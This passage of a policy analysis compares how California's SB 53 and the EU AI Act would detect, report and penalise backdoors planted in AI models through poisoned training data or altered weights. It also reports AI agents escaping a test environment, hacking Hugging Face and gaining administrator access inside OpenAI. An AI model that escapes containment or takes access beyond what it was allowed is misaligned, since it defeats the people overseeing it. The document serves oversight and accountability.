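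ARI's other main objection is that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify that companies do what they promise. ARI expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more positive about the state's ability to verify companies' claims, but still think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

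Companies must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office must also accept reports from the public. A report has to contain only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

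SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so the public won't see them. From January 1, 2027, the office must publish anonymised totals each year. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A backdoor in a model that writes the developer's own code might appear in one of those summaries, if the developer considered the risk catastrophic.

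Regulators are most likely to learn of tampering that hasn't hurt anyone from an employee. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies as a covered employee.

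The whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident more broadly than the rules for company reports do. Their definition includes unauthorized modification of any foundation model's weights that results in death, injury, or damage to or loss of property. A company therefore doesn't have to report a backdoor that has only cost a bank money, but an engineer whose job is to prevent such losses counts as a covered employee.

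Other employees have to rely on an older state law. Kodama and Chen explain that it protects any California-based employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken a statute, including SB 53. This gives detailed frameworks another advantage. If the framework requires two approvals for dataset changes, a data engineer who sees colleagues skipping them has a violation to report. She may not have one if the framework promises only "appropriate" controls. She could perhaps report the poisoning itself as a computer crime, but only if she knew about it.

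Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports it receives with officers and directors every quarter. They need not share them with an officer or director whom an employee has accused of wrongdoing. This channel is one of the few parts of SB 53 that would help in case C, since it gives an engineer who suspects the executive a way to reach the board without the company having to tell the executive.

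### Enforcement in California so far

SB 53's first big test involved an AI model's behaviour, not altered weights. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. Mission Local reported that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes. None of those triggered the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

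Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that most types of reportable incident require actual harm. The exception is deception by a model, but a company may need to investigate before it knows whether the deception meets the law's conditions. They argue that this is backwards, because reports are supposed to produce that information. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They don't mention altered weights by name, but they also suggest reporting events that reveal security failures, which would include case B.

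OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the hack and let outside researchers investigate. But Mission Local reported that the researchers had agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Such limits are a weakness of relying on voluntary disclosure and would matter just as much after an insider attack. Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has an interest in defending the bill, but it would have required annual outside audits, which SB 53 doesn't. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

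The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has been more active. In August he announced a formal investigation of the hack, and *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) adds that his department was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws. On November 16 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI company has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the hack.

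The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because unfair competition claims can rest on breaches of other statutes. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 prohibits similar conduct, but the older laws allow remedies that could cost a company far more than $1 million. SB 53 expressly preserves duties under other laws, so a developer with a carefully vague framework could still face a lawsuit like this one.

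The complaint also shows how much the state depends on companies for information. OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the complaint, it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. In one attack, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. An agent with that access might be able to replace a stored checkpoint, as in case A.

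SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and the Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard instead of the state's. Mission Local noted in September that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. ARI's critique addresses the possibility that Congress will copy SB 53, which could extend the ambiguity about "modification" nationwide.

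### What the EU's AI Office can see and do

A signatory of the EU Code also writes its own framework, but has less control over what the framework must achieve. It must give the AI Office unredacted access to its framework and Model Reports, even if the public sees only summaries. A Model Report must justify any departure from a listed security measure, so a signatory that decides not to check its training data for tampering must explain why in writing. The AI Office can use that document as evidence if the reasons turn out to be poor.

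Vague wording in a framework also protects a developer less in the EU than in California. Article 55 of the AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity whatever the developer has committed to, so a developer could follow its own framework and still break the law.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to fix a problem or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting the fine, it must take into account any commitments the company has made under a code of practice.

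In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission says it expects a company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. Such a company may also receive more requests for information, including about modifications to its models "throughout their entire lifecycle". The Commission presumably means changes the company makes itself, but having to account for all of those would make it harder for the company to overlook a change it hadn't approved.

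European whistleblowers can contact the AI Office through an online tool. Since August 2026, employees whose contracts are governed by EU law have had enforceable protection against retaliation. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Unlike SB 53's special protection, this promise doesn't depend on the person's job. It would cover a data engineer in case B if the backdoor could cause harm on a large enough scale.

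### Case B from discovery to penalty

Suppose the employee in case B adds her poisoned conversations, and a colleague finds the backdoor before the model launches. California doesn't require the company to report it, because nobody has been hurt. The Attorney General would probably learn of it only if the company or an employee told him. He could then seek a penalty if the company had broken a promise in its framework, or argue that the framework was defective because it didn't cover tampering with training.

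In Europe, the same discovery might be only a near miss, with no reporting deadline. But the company may have to update its Model Report, which the AI Office would see, and the office could ask how the company had checked its data. The company would have a good defence if it had checked the whole dataset and missed a few hundred subtle examples. If it had skipped the check and had no adequate substitute, it would risk a fine for inadequate security, even though the backdoor never reached a customer.

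Now suppose nobody finds the backdoor in June. The model launches, writes faulty code for a hospital, and a patient dies in October. That month, the company learns that its model wrote the code, but it doesn't trace the fault to altered weights until December.

The Code's ten-day deadline would start in October, because it runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. SB 53's 15 days run from when the company discovers an unauthorized modification that caused a death, so they would probably not start until it learned of the modification in December. The AI Office might therefore hear about the death two months before California did.

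The AI Office would also receive more information than California would. Kodama and Chen note that signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must analyse the root cause and describe the chain of events, so the company would eventually have to explain how the poisoned conversations got into its dataset. In California, a short statement that someone had altered the model's weights and a patient had died might be enough.
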